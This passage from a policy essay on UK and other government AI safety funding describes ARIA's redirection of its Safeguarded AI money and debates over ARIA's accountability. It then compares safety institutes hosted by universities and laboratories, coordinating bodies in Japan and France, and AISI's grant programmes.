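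Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple concluded he would probably choose none of them. AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

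The decision shows the purpose of ARIA's freedom, since a manager who had to spend the £18 million as planned would have had good reason to choose a winning bid anyway. But the teams preparing bids lost much of that effort, and researchers may be less willing to apply to a funder that can cancel so late. Dalrymple also relied on a forecast that companies' models would be good at using the tools. If they turn out to be poor at it, ARIA will have given up the specialised work that could have filled the gap.

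ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It then dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy networks, and made cybersecurity the main use of the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had counted on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. Teams with existing projects could finish them, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains.

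Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. A second reason for the changes, according to her revised thesis, was that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme changed its purpose as well as its method. It originally aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI by changing how people deploy it. It now mainly uses AI to build software that is harder for attackers, including those with AI, to break. This is useful safety work, but a government that had funded the first aim might not have chosen the second, and ARIA's rules did not let ministers make that choice.

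By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. In a call for cybersecurity projects that closed on 1 July, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify critical software and others to attack it. It has since opened a rolling call for more builders and reviews applications every quarter. The builders will work in eight-week cycles, and a central partner will attack each finished system. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given quarter. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

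### What ARIA gives up

ARIA's mathematicians can prove theorems without early access to an unreleased model, and they can publish without waiting for a company to fix a flaw. Being at arm's length from ministers would be a serious handicap for testing dangerous capabilities. AISI can offer a company advice on safety decisions and a link to the intelligence agencies in return for access, whereas ARIA can mainly offer research funding.

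Distance from ministers also makes research harder to put to use. AISI's staff can brief officials before a decision is made, whereas ARIA's researchers mostly depend on a company or department choosing to adopt what they produce. ARIA has some connections to government, since the chief scientific adviser sits on its board and Clifford used to advise the prime minister. It also signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025, which could bring ARIA's tools to people who test the latest models.

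DSIT requires ARIA to engage with the government's national security networks and to employ or hire a vetted security adviser, so ARIA is not cut off from secret information. But most of the people it funds work in universities and companies, where sharing classified material would require vetting and secure premises.

There is little evidence yet on whether ARIA's freedom produces better research. Its annual report gives figures such as the number of new programmes (eight, against a target of seven) and the share of quarterly reports that staff answered within 30 working days (96%). It also describes a team that developed a battery for Arctic observation in three months, which ARIA thinks could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. ARIA chose this example itself, and nobody ran the same project with traditional funding for comparison.

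Phillips wants people to wait ten years before judging ARIA, and its first formal review is due in 2032. He also worries that a small budget could make even that review inconclusive. If few of ARIA's projects succeed, reviewers may not know whether it chose badly or funded too few. He told Statecraft that ARIA would soon have £400 million a year, which he thought was about the budget of one DARPA office, but it spent less than half of that in 2025–26.

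### Distance and accountability

Critics object that an agency can hardly spend public money freely and still be accountable to the public. When asked in Parliament in May 2026 which projects ARIA was delivering, Narayan (2026), in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, named a few broad fields and referred the questioner to ARIA's website. Ministers do not choose ARIA's projects, so they can reasonably say they know little about them.

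Phillips replied that ordinary oversight can waste money. He recalled meetings in which officials agreed that a rule would make an investment worse value for money, but kept it so they could show a parliamentary committee they had followed the process. He also argued that making researchers explain their plans years in advance makes the work easier to oversee but harder to adapt. ARIA's redirection of £18 million supports this point.

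Parliament can still find out a good deal about ARIA. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts and can investigate whether it gets value for money. ARIA's chief executive is an accounting officer and must appear before the Public Accounts Committee when summoned. DSIT can demand ARIA's records. ARIA must publish the names of those it funds, unless national security prevents it.

ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act is the weakest part of the arrangement. Clark (2025), in *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, defended it for the government, arguing that ARIA was a small body with limited capacity to handle requests. But Unlock Democracy's *Freedom of Information, but only if no questions are asked* pointed out that DARPA, which works on military technology, is subject to the equivalent American law. The Information Commissioner's Office argued against the exemption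 while Parliament was debating the bill, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. The Office later ruled that the government had to release its internal discussions of the exemption, which openDemocracy's *Revealed* published. The argument from size has also weakened, since ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026 and its leaders say it has left its start-up phase.

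People can ask DSIT for the information it holds about ARIA, but ARIA does not have to give DSIT anything more to help it answer. They can also ask ARIA directly for environmental information. Prospect's *Uncovering the secrets of ARIA* (2025) criticised ARIA for claiming that some environmental information was not environmental. A writer for Wonkhe, a higher education site, described the resulting transparency as "tightly controlled".

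Hiring a few staff to answer freedom of information requests would cost very little compared with a research budget of more than £100 million, and would not slow down decisions about projects. ARIA's exemptions from procurement rules and repeated business cases are easier to defend, because they save programme directors time on every purchase. A government copying ARIA could keep those exemptions and drop the one from freedom of information.

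### Institutes inside universities and laboratories

Creating an agency by statute takes years, so some governments have given AI safety work to an organisation that already employs scientists. In May 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. South Korea opened an institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory, that November. Canada announced an institute the same month, with C$50 million over five years, and split the research between two organisations.

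| Institute or stream | Who employs the researchers | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Mainly the university | The centre, within national priorities |
| South Korea | ETRI | The institute's leaders, within tasks from the science ministry |
| Canada, CIFAR stream | Mostly universities | Researchers propose and CIFAR selects |
| Canada, National Research Council stream | The council, a federal research body | The government sets the priorities |

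Canada comes closest to separating the two cultures. CIFAR, a research charity that brings together academics from many universities, runs a stream suited to open questions on which experts disagree, while the National Research Council can take on a task that a department needs done. This division matches the argument for leaving early research free and directing work whose use is already clear. But someone still has to pass findings between the two streams, and a university researcher may discover a problem that only the government's team has the authority to follow up.

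A safety institute hosted by another organisation has to work within that organisation's bureaucracy. Singapore's researchers can use a university's hiring system, laboratories and doctoral students, and can publish as academics do, but they also depend on university contracts and promotion rules. ETRI answers to the South Korean government for its budget. A government laboratory with a separate name may therefore give its researchers little more freedom than a department would, particularly over what to study.

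Hosted institutes can do useful testing without special access. AISI announced that Singapore and several other countries joined it in July 2025 for an exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Researchers can develop such methods on models that are already public. But an institute needs a model before its launch to influence that launch, and companies have less reason to offer early access to a university centre than to a government that can share intelligence about threats. A university also needs vetted staff and secure rooms before it can handle such intelligence.

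No good public comparison of these institutes' performance exists. They differ in budget, age and tasks, so counting their papers would reveal little about how the host affects their work. More useful measures would be how long they take to hire a researcher, how often the ministry changes their projects, and whether anyone has acted on their results.

### Coordinating bodies

Japan and France tried to avoid building a large new laboratory. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity and technical standards. The institute's secretariat links ministries and public research organisations, and much of its early work was producing guidance, such as a guide to red-teaming.

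In January 2025, France announced INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI with no separate legal existence. It brings together the state's cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a testing laboratory and a group of government data experts. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer it together. The researchers stay with their own employers.

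This design costs little and uses experts who already have jobs, equipment and, in some cases, clearance. It gives the coordinator easy access to ministers, but no large team of its own. If Inria's researchers have other priorities when a new model appears, the coordinator has to persuade them to help. The researchers gain no new freedom, because their employers' rules still apply.

Coordination also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. If a member organisation tests a model badly, the minister may hear from the employer, the steering office and the institute, each of which controlled part of the work. Britain had a simpler relationship with Inria, which became a research partner of AISI in February 2024, and the two organisations could each go on managing their own staff.

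A coordinating body can still build relationships with developers. Anthropic, for example, signed a cooperation agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025. Such an agreement does not necessarily give an institute early access to models, and a small secretariat may need outside testers to use any access it receives. Neither country has published evidence showing whether coordination produced better or faster tests than a single laboratory could have.

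### Grants to outside researchers

A government can also fund researchers at their existing institutions. AISI did this with its Systemic Safety Grants, which opened on 15 October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 each. It announced 20 winners on 3 April 2025.

AISI's larger programme, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus cloud computing for some projects. Researchers proposed their own approaches to problems AISI had set out, and outside experts advised on the selection. This leaves AISI some control over the agenda and gives researchers most of the control over method. AISI took a little under seven months to announce the first 60 projects.

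The project's partners include ARIA, Canada's institute, charities and AI companies. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, about a fifth. If the whole fund went to the first 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average, enough for a small team for a couple of years. The company money pays for more research but recreates some of the conflict of interest that public funding is supposed to avoid. The conflict is milder here than in testing, since a company gains from better alignment methods whoever invents them. It would be more serious if a project set out to show that OpenAI's approach could not work.

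Grants avoid most of AISI's hiring problems. A mathematician in another country can take part without moving to London, passing a residence test or accepting a civil-service salary. Grant holders can usually publish in the ordinary academic way. But they get no automatic access to unreleased models or secret intelligence, and they are unlikely to be present when a minister asks what a result means. AISI's own researchers can help by passing on questions and findings, but this takes time they could spend on research.

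Grant holders also have to report to their funders. ARIA's planned £18 million award combined technical milestones with quarterly reports on progress and cost. The public announcements of AISI's grants contain little detail on how often researchers must report or what happens if they abandon their original idea. Those terms matter more than the word "grant", because a researcher who needs permission for every change of direction may have less freedom than a civil servant with a sympathetic manager.

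It is too early to know whether the Alignment Project will produce methods that developers use. Even if it does, some of the researchers might have done the same work with other funding. AISI could investigate this by keeping its selection scores and following both the applicants who narrowly won and those who narrowly missed out. If the two groups later produced similar work, the grants would have made less difference than a list of successful projects would suggest.
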